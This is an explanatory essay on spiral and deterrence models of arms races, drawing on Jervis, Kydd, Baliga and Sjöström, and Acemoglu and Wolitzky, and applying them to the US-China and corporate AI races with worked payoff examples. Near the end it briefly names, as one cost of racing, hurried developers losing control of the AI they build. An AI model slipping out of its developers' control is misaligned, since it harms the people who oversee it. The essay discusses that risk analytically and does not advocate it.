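# Spiral and deterrence models of AI races: how much of the competition rests on misread intentions

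## Two explanations of arms races: mutual fear and failed deterrence

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up their power, largely in response to each other. Scholars of international relations have two standard explanations for such races and for the wars that sometimes follow. In the first, mutual fear, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. In the second, failed deterrence, one side wants more than safety and presses on because it doubts that anyone will stop it. The explanations call for opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages one that wants more than safety.

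People now use both explanations in arguments about artificial intelligence. For states, "AI race" mostly means the contest between the United States and China over the most capable AI systems, the chips and data centres behind them, and their military and economic uses. For companies, it means the contest among developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to build and sell the strongest models first. Some people in both contests expect AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work) and then superintelligence (AI far beyond them), which makes second place look dangerous. Racing means going faster or taking more risks than the participants would choose if their rivals held back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) applied the mutual-fear explanation to the United States and China. That explanation fits companies less well because it assumes there is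 no government above the rivals, and companies have governments that can enforce contracts and rules.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He described how a group with no authority above it has to worry that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power.

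The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about the same time, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* and in a 1951 book. He attributed it more to fear and human failings than to the lack of a world government. In his account, two governments may both want peace, but neither can see that the other does. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their suspicion of each other.

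In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis observed that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, and he asked when this dilemma is severe and when it is mild. (Writers in this field describe states as single actors, meaning the leaders and officials who decide.) A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a fleet could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

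Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why actors with a shared goal may still fail to cooperate. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. In an arms race, the equivalent ranking, from best to worst, is both sides holding back, arming alone, both arming, and facing an armed rival unarmed. An actor with these preferences is a security seeker, which would restrain itself if it were confident its rival would too. A greedy actor wants gains beyond its own safety. It likes arming alone best, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would race even against a restrained rival.

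How confident a security seeker has to be depends on what it could lose. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint pays once *p* passes one half. Now make the worst outcome ruinous, worth −8 instead of 1. Restraint pays only if *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but they match Jervis's view that the cost of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A government that correctly put the chance of restraint at 80 percent would still arm. (Bayesian models of trust refine this calculation by letting each side revise *p* as it watches the other.)

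Officials sometimes don't consider mutual restraint. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's defence planners about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did. Jervis noticed that Nicholson left out the case in which neither built.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

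Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, contrasted the two explanations of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want safety. Leaders on one side arm or make threats, expecting the other side to behave better. The other side becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first leaders conclude that they were too mild and threaten harder. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, according to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course handout on Jervis's chapter.

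Two failures of empathy keep the process going. Leaders who know that their own arms are defensive assume that the rival knows it too. If the rival objects, they take the objection as proof of bad intentions. Jervis found a clear example in the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should recall the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them.

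The usual illustration of a spiral is the naval race before 1914. Germany built up its fleet to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and seeking closer ties with France, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer on the two models.

In the deterrence model, by contrast, one side is greedy and the other wants to keep what it has. The defender's leaders make a concession, wrongly expecting it to satisfy the aggressor, who takes it for weakness and asks for more. When the defender finally threatens to resist, the aggressor wrongly assumes it is bluffing and starts a war that clearer resolve might have prevented. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought that giving Hitler the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, would meet his demands. Hitler concluded that Britain would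 not fight for its allies.

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, called the spiral and deterrence models the "World War I" and "World War II" models, but warned that they only approximate those wars. He thought that Hitler would have fought even if he had understood his opponents, and that European leaders may have judged one another's intentions fairly well before 1914. Historians need archival evidence to determine whether 1914 and the Cold War were really spirals.

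The choice of model matters because each remedy is harmful in the wrong case. Conciliation can end a spiral, but a greedy rival will take the concession and demand more. Firmness can stop that rival, though it confirms the fears of a frightened one. Partly because British leaders blamed the First World War on avoidable mistakes, they were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances and chose a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its position.

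Jervis therefore thought that the two camps disagreed less about theory than about the adversary. During the Cold War, people who believed that the Soviet Union mainly feared the West argued for conciliation, and people who believed that it wanted to expand argued for deterrence. To settle the dispute, they needed evidence about Soviet aims rather than arguments about general theory.

The MIT handout gives some conditions for choosing between firmness and concessions. Firmness is safest when the other side is an aggressor and knows that it is one. It is more dangerous when the other side's leaders sincerely believe their claims are legitimate. Concessions to a strong state carry extra risk because its leaders will more readily credit their own threats for the result. Concessions are also riskier when they add to the other side's power, since it could use one gain to take the next. Advanced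 AI chips seem likely to add to a state's power in this way.

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, showed that the deterrence model assumes a highly expansionist adversary that shares few interests with the defender and knows the defender is peaceful. The model also assumes that the adversary sees concessions as weakness and expects a defender who gives way on one issue to give way on others. Deterrence theory in general does not require all of these assumptions. Glaser also separated greed from insecurity, which the simple models treat as alternatives. A state can have both, in varying degrees. Threats may then increase its fear while concessions encourage its ambition, so a policy based on either model alone will go wrong.

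Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders like to think well of themselves, so they miss how threatening they look. Restraint is also easier to overlook than a dramatic hostile act such as deploying a new weapon. Jervis noted in 1988 that few American officials or analysts had remarked on the lack of a Soviet strategic build-up in the preceding years. He based his judgement on cases, though, and conceded that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, so little is known about how accurately countries on good terms perceive each other.

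### Offence dominance and distinguishability

The damage that fear can do depends partly on technology and geography. In his 1978 article Jervis singled out two variables.

One is offence dominance, a condition in which attacking or moving first is much more advantageous than defending or waiting. Its budget side is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, a $100 million build-up leads to a response of $50 million, then one of $25 million, and the race fades out. If the defender needs $1.20, each response is larger than the last. Its timing side is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. This matters most in a crisis, when leaders who would rather not fight may attack because they fear the other side will strike first.

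The other variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell defensive or civilian capabilities from offensive ones. When the difference is clear, security seekers can recognise one another by what they build, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to acquire offensive weapons before it attacks. Jervis compared nuclear missiles on land with those on submarines. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or hit the rival's missiles in a first strike, so an observer could infer little about intentions from their number. Submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were unsuited to hunting other submarines, so each side could add more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

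Together the two variables produce four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive capabilities look alike** | The most dangerous case. Security seekers buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Security seekers can arm moderately and react slowly. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
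| **Offensive and defensive capabilities look different** | Security seekers can avoid threatening each other, but aggression may succeed, so they must watch for warning signs. | The safest case. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

European leaders before 1914 acted as if they were in the table's most dangerous case, because they believed that a quick offensive would win and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that Europe would have been in the safest case if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Whether AI favours the first mover is still disputed, and leaders could again act on a mistaken belief.

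Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, defensive technology and better-informed leaders can do much less than Jervis hoped.

### Spirals without misperception

People often use "spiral" for any conflict that feeds on itself, which hides important differences. In his teaching note *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. He separates three processes with different causes and cures.

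The first is a tragedy that involves no misperception. Leaders take a step they know will threaten the other side because they see no other way to make their own country safe, though they would avoid the harm if they could. The other side responds with hostility, as they expected. Both governments escalate knowingly, so telling them more about each other's motives would not help.

A spiral can also start when leaders threaten other states on purpose, in the false belief that threats make others give in. When the target resists, they threaten harder. Van Evera counts Kaiser Wilhelm II among these leaders. To avoid this kind of spiral, leaders need to learn that states more often join forces against a threat than submit to it.

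In the remaining type, leaders harm a rival's interests without realising it. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, in 1950, US officials did not understand that China considered it vital to keep them away. Leaders who make this mistake see the rival's response as unprovoked malice and retaliate. Here it does help leaders to study the rival's interests and an unflattering history of their own country's conduct. Van Evera prefers to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and to call the tragic ones security-dilemma conflicts.

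A chain of moves and countermoves therefore does not show which process is at work. In Jervis's example, tension between the United States and Japan rose steadily from the 1930s up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Each exchange mostly revealed an existing clash of aims, although the sequence looks like a spiral and both sides made errors. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. A sequence of chip export controls and retaliation would, on its own, be just as ambiguous.

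### Causes of race pressure and the misperception component

Four causes can therefore push rivals to race, and they can operate together:

- Misread intentions. One side believes that the other is aggressive, or more aggressive than it is, although the available evidence does not support this. Better analysis could correct the belief.
- Calibrated uncertainty. One side has doubts about the other that match the evidence. Intentions are hard to observe, and they can change with a new leader. Correcting errors leaves such doubt in place; only new evidence, for instance from inspections, can reduce it.
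- Conflicting aims. At least one side is greedy, or the two want things that they cannot both have. Two countries that each feel safe only with the larger army fall under this heading, even if neither wants to attack.
- Offence dominance. Moving first pays so well, or being second costs so much, that even security seekers with considerable trust in each other cannot afford to wait.

The misperception component is the part of racing that would stop if each side had accurate beliefs about the other's intentions. Estimating it means comparing the actual race with an imagined one in which those beliefs are accurate and everything else, including aims and technology, stays the same. Jervis (2001) used a similar test in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* He reasoned that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, the two sides would have avoided much of the conflict had they been able to discern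 each other's motives or read each other's archives.

Open archives would go further than accurate beliefs, however, because they would remove honest doubt about a rival's present aims as well as error. "Accurate" in the definition means as good as the evidence allows, so calibrated uncertainty does not count towards the misperception component. Even if rivals knew each other's present aims perfectly, neither government could guarantee that it would stay peaceful. Jervis also described "deep" security dilemmas, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own demands for security prevent a settlement.

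Correcting beliefs can also intensify competition. Jervis wrote that Britain and France would have fought much earlier if they had understood Hitler. When one side underestimates a greedy rival, the misperception component is negative, because accurate beliefs would increase the racing.

Misperception is hard to measure because the outcome doesn't show whether an official's judgment was sound. If an official puts the chance that a rival is aggressive at nine in ten and the rival turns out to be peaceful, the estimate may still have been sound, because one in ten such rivals should be peaceful. People also reach correct conclusions by poor reasoning. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office saw through Hitler early, but he simply said that he knew the Germans better, and Jervis doubted that he had better evidence or arguments than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

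The definition covers only beliefs about intentions. Beliefs about capabilities, such as what a weapon can do or who is ahead, can also drive a race, and they must be corrected separately. Jervis thought the leaders of 1914 might well have held back if they had known the war would last four years. In that sense, their misperception of what fighting would bring caused the war, and even a completely honest exchange about intentions would not have corrected it.

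The distinction matters for AI because so much of the uncertainty concerns the technology. Meserole named two unknowns that could worsen the rivalry between the United States and China: how armed forces will use AI in battle, and how powerful it will become. He suggested reducing the uncertainty about use through war games and public demonstrations, such as a Chinese naval test with more than 50 drones. Demonstrations give military planners some help by showing what a system can do today, but they cannot show how powerful AI will become. A government that reads its rival's intentions correctly may still race because it expects the winner to gain an insurmountable military edge.

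## Formal theory: when correct beliefs would end a race and when they would not

Game theorists have expressed the spiral model mathematically, which lets them work out exactly what each side would have to believe before it held back. In some models, accurate beliefs are enough for both sides to hold back, while in others both sides judge each other correctly and race anyway.

### The same race with different payoffs

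Suppose a security seeker values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 1, and restraining itself alone at 0. If the rival restrains itself with probability *q*, restraint has an expected value of 4*q*, and racing has an expected value of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds 1/2.

Suppose the evidence supports a *q* of 0.8, but the government believes it is 0.4. The government expects 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it races. With the correct figure it would expect 3.2 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it would hold back. If the rival is a security seeker that has made the same mistake, correcting both beliefs ends the race, which means all of the racing belonged to the misperception component.

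Ending the race requires correcting both sides' beliefs. The 0.8 figure is the chance that the rival would restrain itself once it too had accurate beliefs. A rival that is still frightened will race, however peaceful its aims, and a government that knows this will race as well. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) proves this point more generally. Even if everyone knows that one side is peaceful, both sides race when that side has too little trust in the other. Two security seekers that fully trust each other's motives can still get stuck in a race if each expects the other to race, because such games can have more than one equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side would change on its own).

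If being the only one to hold back is more dangerous, so that this outcome is worth −5 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4*q* − 5(1 − *q*) and beats racing only when *q* exceeds 6/7, or about 86 percent. A government that correctly puts *q* at 0.8 expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. It races even though its belief is correct, and only greater certainty would persuade it to stop.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other original numbers stay the same, racing is worth 1 + 4*q* and restraint is worth 4*q*, so racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the government believes. Greed can produce this case, if the actor wants the territory, money or dominance that a lead would bring. Offence dominance can also produce it, because a security seeker may value racing alone at 5 if winning would make it safe for good, while mutual restraint would leave the rival free to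 try again later. An observer who sees only the racing cannot tell these motives apart. But a security seeker would lose interest in the lead if it could be safe without one, whereas a greedy actor would still want it.

Accurate beliefs can also start a race. Suppose the evidence supports a *q* of 0.3, but a trusting government believes it is 0.8. Under the original payoffs, the government restrains itself at first, then begins to race when it lowers its estimate to 0.3.

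| Payoffs | Evidence and belief | Restraint pays when | Effect of accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (4, 3, 1, 0) | Evidence supports 0.8, government believes 0.4 | *q* > 1/2 | The race ends |
| Original (4, 3, 1, 0) | Evidence supports 0.3, government believes 0.8 | *q* > 1/2 | A race starts |
| Restraining alone worth −5 | Evidence supports 0.8, government believes 0.8 | *q* > 6/7 | None: the belief is already accurate and the race goes on |
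| Racing alone worth 5 | Any | Never | None: the race goes on |

Glaser's 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*, offers a way to sort these cases by separating motives, information and material conditions. Motives are how much a state wants safety and how much it wants other gains. Information is what the state knows about its rival's motives, and about what the rival believes the state's own motives are. Material conditions include relative power, the balance between offence and defence, and how easily the two can be told apart. Accurate beliefs change only the information, which *q* reflects in the example. The greedy actor's 5 reflects a motive, and the −5 reflects material conditions.

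Governments can sometimes change the material conditions instead. *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, gives the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned missile defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate for a nuclear strike. This could help without either government thinking better of the other's motives, because each had less to lose if its trust turned out to be misplaced. In the example above, this is like moving the −5 back towards 0.

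A bigger advantage for the attacker does not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter attacks. As the attacker's advantage grows, their welfare falls at first and then partly recovers. This result is only about welfare, though, and states can become better off without trusting each other more.

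### When suspicion is reasonable

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his models around the question of where *q* comes from and how it should change as the rivals watch each other. He defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that when one state builds up its forces, others can rationally come to fear it and conclude that it is more aggressive than they had thought. Writers often blame psychological bias for this common pattern, but it can occur without such bias.

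Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 20 percent. Greedy states always build up their forces, and security seekers do so a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 greedy ones and 20 security seekers would build. A government that sees a build-up should therefore raise its estimate to 50 percent, and it makes an error only if it goes higher. If it assumes that a security seeker would never build, it becomes certain that the rival is greedy. The leaders Jervis describes make this mistake when they take for granted that the rival knows it has nothing to fear.

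Growing suspicion on both sides doesn't prove misperception. In this example, the rise from 20 to 50 percent is justified and only the rise from 50 to 100 percent is a mistake. To measure how much of the rise is misperception, an analyst has to know how often a peaceful state in the rival's position would have done the same thing, which is much harder to establish than whether suspicion has grown.

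The same reasoning gives security seekers a way out of the race. If greedy states always build, a state that refrains shows that it isn't greedy. But refraining is dangerous. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd analysed a two-round game in which restraint in the first round can create trust for the second.

In the −5 version of the worked example, the chance that the rival is a security seeker is 0.8, and a greedy actor values racing alone at 5. In a single round, the security seeker races. If there is a second round, and everyone treats racing in the first as proof of greed, a security seeker that starts with restraint risks −5 but learns which type of rival it faces. It can then continue mutual restraint with another security seeker or protect itself by racing against a greedy rival. If it races at the start, it will face a race in the second round whichever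 type the rival is. When the two rounds matter equally, starting with restraint is worth 5.6 in total and starting with racing 3.6.

However, a greedy actor can pretend to be a security seeker. If both rounds matter equally, it gets a payoff of 6.4 by showing restraint first and racing later, but only 5.2 by racing throughout. Pretending becomes unprofitable only if the first round matters sufficiently more than the second. With these numbers, the signal works if the first round matters between 1.6 and 6 times as much. Below that range, greedy actors also show restraint, so restraint doesn't reveal which type an actor is. Above it, security seekers find restraint too risky to try.

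This is a costly signal, an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. Governments have also tried such signals. A costly signal reduces honest doubt by providing new evidence, so if it ends a race between well-calibrated rivals, that racing was not part of the misperception component.

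Kydd thought security seekers could often identify one another. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, also from 1997, he pointed to evidence that governments cannot easily fake, such as their ideology, their treatment of minorities at home, their conduct towards weaker neighbours and their military policy. Democracies reveal the most because they debate policy in public. Outsiders see less of this debate in a closed political system, so they have more reason to stay unsure of its intentions.

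In his 2005 book, Kydd was optimistic about spirals. Two security seekers can end up in conflict if they happen to get misleading evidence about each other, but he expected such cases to be a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves, because evidence is more often accurate than misleading. If he is right, at least one side in most serious rivalries wants more than safety.

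### How a small chance of greed spreads

Kydd's models contain two kinds of state, and if greedy ones are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) reaches a far more pessimistic result by letting governments differ by degree.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money, but doesn't know the other's. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9. A government that has no weapon when its rival builds one loses 18, and a government that builds alone gains 0.09. The one government in a hundred with a cost below 0.09 is greedy, meaning that it will build whatever its rival does. The other 99 would prefer that nobody built.

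Each government now considers what the other will do. If 1 percent of possible rivals are going to build, the danger of being caught unarmed is just large enough that every government with a cost below about 0.27 should build, which is 3 percent of them. But if 3 percent will build, the danger is larger, and governments with somewhat higher costs should build too. That raises the share to 7 percent, then to 15, 31 and 62 percent, and finally to everyone. The governments reason through all of this before any of them has built anything. The only equilibrium is an arms race, which happens with certainty.

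Nobody in this model has a false belief, so misperception contributes nothing to the race. Each government correctly thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the other would prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. Jervis had suggested that spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them, but these governments understand the spiral perfectly and race because they reason it through.

The result depends on how costs are distributed across governments. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" requires that, for every cost *c*, the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least *c*. An even spread of costs meets this condition. If most governments strongly dislike building and very few are nearly willing, fear eventually stops pushing more of them to build, and the chain ends. The chain also stops if one side's preferences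 are public, because fear spreads only when there is doubt on both sides. The mathematics can't determine which distribution fits real governments, so an optimist should focus on that question.

Talking seems unlikely to help the two governments. Either can easily claim to be peaceful, no court enforces what they say, and each wants its rival to stay unarmed whether or not it plans to arm itself. One might therefore expect every government to profess peace and be ignored. Baliga and Sjöström also showed that an arms race is still certain under the most obvious honest arrangement, in which tougher governments admit to being hawks and milder ones say they are doves.

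They found a stranger arrangement that does work, which divides governments into three groups. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs and include all the greedy ones. "Normal" governments, the great majority if greed is rare, have high costs and arm only if they are almost sure the rival will. "Fairly tough" governments are in between and care most about matching what the rival does. The fairly tough say they are hawks, while the very tough and the normal both say they are doves.

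If both sides announce "hawk," neither builds, because each has revealed that it is tough but not greedy. If one announces "hawk" and the other "dove," both build. If both announce "dove," normal governments hold back and very tough ones build.

Each type of government has a reason to describe itself as it does. A normal government calls itself a dove because calling itself a hawk would get it into far more races. A very tough government also calls itself a dove, because most governments that do so are normal and will stay unarmed while it builds. A fairly tough government calls itself a hawk, giving up the chance of avoiding a race with a dove in return for knowing what its rival will do.

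Talk works by keeping fear from spreading. Without it, the very tough frighten the fairly tough, who then frighten everyone else. With it, the fairly tough identify themselves, so a normal government that hears "dove" has only the rare very tough ones to worry about and can accept the risk. As greedy types become rarer, the probability of a race falls from one to nearly zero.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that any talk that makes an arms race less than certain will sometimes lead normal governments to trust a liar, and they see Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as a real case of an insincere dove. Talk makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores what is said. Talk has no effect when each side would race even against a restrained rival. If the advantage of striking first is large enough to put both sides in that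 position, the problem is one of deterrence.

In later work, Baliga and Sjöström asked how a third party could manipulate a conflict like this. Their 2004 article had already suggested that extremists who dislike reduced tensions might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming.

### Misread actions

Kydd's optimism depends on rivals learning from each other's conduct, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky showed how that learning can fail. In their model, the rivals meet over many rounds and take turns moving first. Greedy actors always race. When a security seeker restrains itself, the other side usually sees restraint but occasionally sees racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this error "misperception". The observer may be drawing a sensible conclusion from a misleading observation, which is different from holding a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

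Restraint is easier to start when the governments move in turn. In the −5 version of the worked example, a government that correctly put the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.8 raced, partly because it hoped to be racing alone. If it moves first and its rival can see the move, it can't hope for that, because the rival will answer racing with racing. Restraint is now worth 2.2 and racing 1, so the government restrains itself, even though its belief about the rival hasn't changed. Restraint remains the better choice unless the rival misreads more than one restrained move in six.

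Suppose the rate is one in twenty and two countries, A and B, are both security seekers that initially see a 20 percent chance that the other is greedy. A restrains itself in the first round, but B by chance misreads this as racing. B's estimate of the chance that A is greedy jumps to 83 percent, so B races in the second round.

A sees this but doesn't know what B saw. Even after allowing for the possibility that B misread its move, or that it has just misread B's, A raises the probability it assigns to B being greedy from 20 to 72 percent. A will risk restraint only while that probability is below about 30 percent, so it races in the third round. B sees A race, as it expected, and races again. Both race in every later round, and neither ever finds out that the other wanted peace.

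Now suppose A knows whenever B misreads its move. A understands that even a peaceful B would be frightened and would race, so it doesn't treat B's racing as a sign of greed. A keeps restraining itself on each of its turns until B reads the move correctly. Since a greedy actor would never restrain itself in this model, B then knows that A isn't greedy, and both restrain themselves from then on. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that when both sides can see every misreading, two security seekers eventually cooperate with probability one.

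In practice, governments rarely know how their rivals have read them, so each side gives a different account of how the conflict began. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Taiwan as an example. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin said that American policy had not changed and that China's had. China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, replied that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were the ones changing the status quo.

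The beliefs that sustain the trap are as good as each side's evidence allows, so on a strict reading the resulting race falls outside the misperception component. Talks could still end it if the two governments told each other how they had interpreted each other's moves. That would be more useful than exchanging more assurances about peaceful aims.

Better observation alone may help less than one would expect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also studied rivals with short memories, who know the current state of the relationship but not how it got there. They fall into conflict after a misreading, but later try peace again because they realise that almost any pair would have stumbled into conflict by then. In the −5 example with a misreading rate of one in twenty, they make a fresh start every 18 rounds and fail to cooperate about 36 percent of the time. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, they make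 a fresh start only every 73 rounds, because an apparent act of aggression is then much stronger evidence of greed and each conflict lasts longer. The time without cooperation falls only to about 30 percent, and would never drop below about 28 percent however rare misreadings became.

This contradicts Kydd's expectation that tragic conflicts become a small share of the total as information improves. His result holds for a game that the rivals play once. Which result applies to real governments depends on whether they have long memories and good records of past incidents, or behave more like Acemoglu and Wolitzky's forgetful dynasties. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict does disappear if the rivals' initial suspicion falls along with the rate of misreading.

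Visible moves can also restrain greedy actors. An actor that values racing alone at 5 will race in the simultaneous game whatever it believes. But if its rival can see the move and answer it, racing leads to a mutual race worth 1 and restraint leads to mutual restraint worth 4, so the greedy actor holds back, as the deterrence model predicts. If the rival sometimes misreads restraint, it cannot be sure that apparent cheating is real, so it doesn't always retaliate, and the greedy actor exploits this. Against a rival with the original payoffs, it races about 5 percent of the time when the misreading rate is 5 percent, and about 9 percent when the rate is 10 percent. These results assume that the rival can respond in time, so they don't hold if a head start decides the contest.

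### Doubts about the technology

In the models so far, the rivals are unsure about each other. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) instead model two countries that are unsure whether the technology favours offence or defence. If it favours offence, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and each side does better by racing. If it favours defence, the game is a stag hunt, and each would show restraint if it expected the other to.

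Each country makes its own estimate of the balance, with a small error. Suppose that defence has the advantage whenever the true figure is above zero, and that estimates can be wrong by up to one point. A country with an estimate of 1.5 is certain that defence has the advantage. But the true figure could be as low as 0.5 and its rival's estimate as low as −0.5, and a rival with that estimate would not be certain. A country with an estimate of 3.5 can be certain that its rival is certain, but the rival may still doubt that the country itself is certain. With higher estimates, the doubt arises at a later step in this reasoning, but it never disappears.

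The doubt is enough to prevent cooperation. Countries with very low estimates race because they believe offence has the advantage. A country with a slightly higher estimate sees a good chance that its rival has a lower one and will race, so it races too. The same reasoning then applies to every higher estimate in turn. In Acharya and Ramsay's simplest examples, this result holds only if a country needs better than even odds of its rival's restraint before it restrains itself, as in the −5 version. Racing is then the only equilibrium, even when both countries are certain that mutual restraint is possible and that each would return the other's restraint.

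Talk has much less effect in Acharya and Ramsay's model than in Baliga and Sjöström's. They showed that talking changes nothing if only one country can speak and it has a limited set of messages. Under some conditions, it also fails when both can speak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government knows something about itself that the other needs to know, whereas in Acharya and Ramsay's, both countries are trying to learn about the same outside fact, which neither can settle by describing its own preferences. Neither paper claims a result for all such games.

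Acharya and Ramsay treat the layers of "they know that we know" as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how others see them. They don't claim that officials reason through dozens of layers, which would be hard to believe. The model is better read as a warning that rivals' shared confidence in each other's aims may be fragile when, as in AI, nobody is sure what the weapons can do.

### Is there anything to fear without a greedy state?

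The political scientist Randall Schweller challenged the whole approach in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. He argued that if all states want only security, none has anything to fear. In his view, serious conflict requires a state that wants to change the existing order by force, and what scholars call a security dilemma is usually a sensible reaction to such a state.

He is right about the extreme case. If greedy actors could not exist and everyone knew it, *q* could be 1, and restraint would be the better choice even when restraining alone is worth −5. But fear arises as long as a greedy state is possible. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a 1 percent chance that each government is greedy is enough. Neither government is greedy in 98 out of 100 pairs, but they arm anyway because neither can know that the other isn't greedy. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, uncertainty about the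 technology has the same effect even without this doubt.

Schweller's objection still applies to exaggerated fear. A calibrated suspicion has to reflect how common greedy states are and what this particular rival has done. The fact that aggressors have sometimes existed does not justify a leader in putting the chance of greed at 60 percent when the record supports 10.

### Can anyone know a rival's future intentions?

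John Mearsheimer is the best-known advocate of offensive realism, the theory that great powers pursue as much power as they can because nothing else makes them safe. In his 2001 book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he assumed that states can never be certain about each other's intentions. Even if the United States read China's present leaders perfectly, it could not know who would follow them or what they would want. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, goes further and describes politics itself as fundamentally a matter of conflict, with violence always possible. Slenzok (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, notes that his theory inspires much of the current discussion of international politics, particularly about the rivalry between the United States and China.

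The premise is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Governments in the worked example are never certain, yet they restrain themselves at a *q* of 51 percent under the original payoffs and 86 percent under the harsher ones. Uncertainty rules out cooperation only if the threshold is so close to 100 percent that no realistic evidence could raise *q* that far. Rosato also argues that great powers almost always compete, but showing this requires showing that being the only one to hold back is nearly always ruinous.

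A worst-case planner tends to leave out the dangers of racing itself, such as war or, in models built for AI, hurried developers losing control of what they build. Suppose these dangers make a mutual race worth −4 instead of 1. With restraining alone still worth −5, the threshold falls from 6/7 back to 1/2. When a mutual race would be nearly as bad as restraining alone, assuming the worst about the rival is no longer the cautious choice.

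Uncertainty about a rival's future intentions is a more serious difficulty than uncertainty about its present ones, and how serious depends on whether a government can wait to race and still catch up. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the rival is peaceful now, and each year a 3 percent chance that an aggressive leader takes over for good. The chance that the rival is still peaceful in ten years is about 70 percent. If the government can detect the change and start racing then, it can act on something close to the 95 percent, which is above the 6/7 threshold, and hold back for now. If holding back today means it can never catch up, it has to act on the 70 percent, which is below the threshold, so it races.

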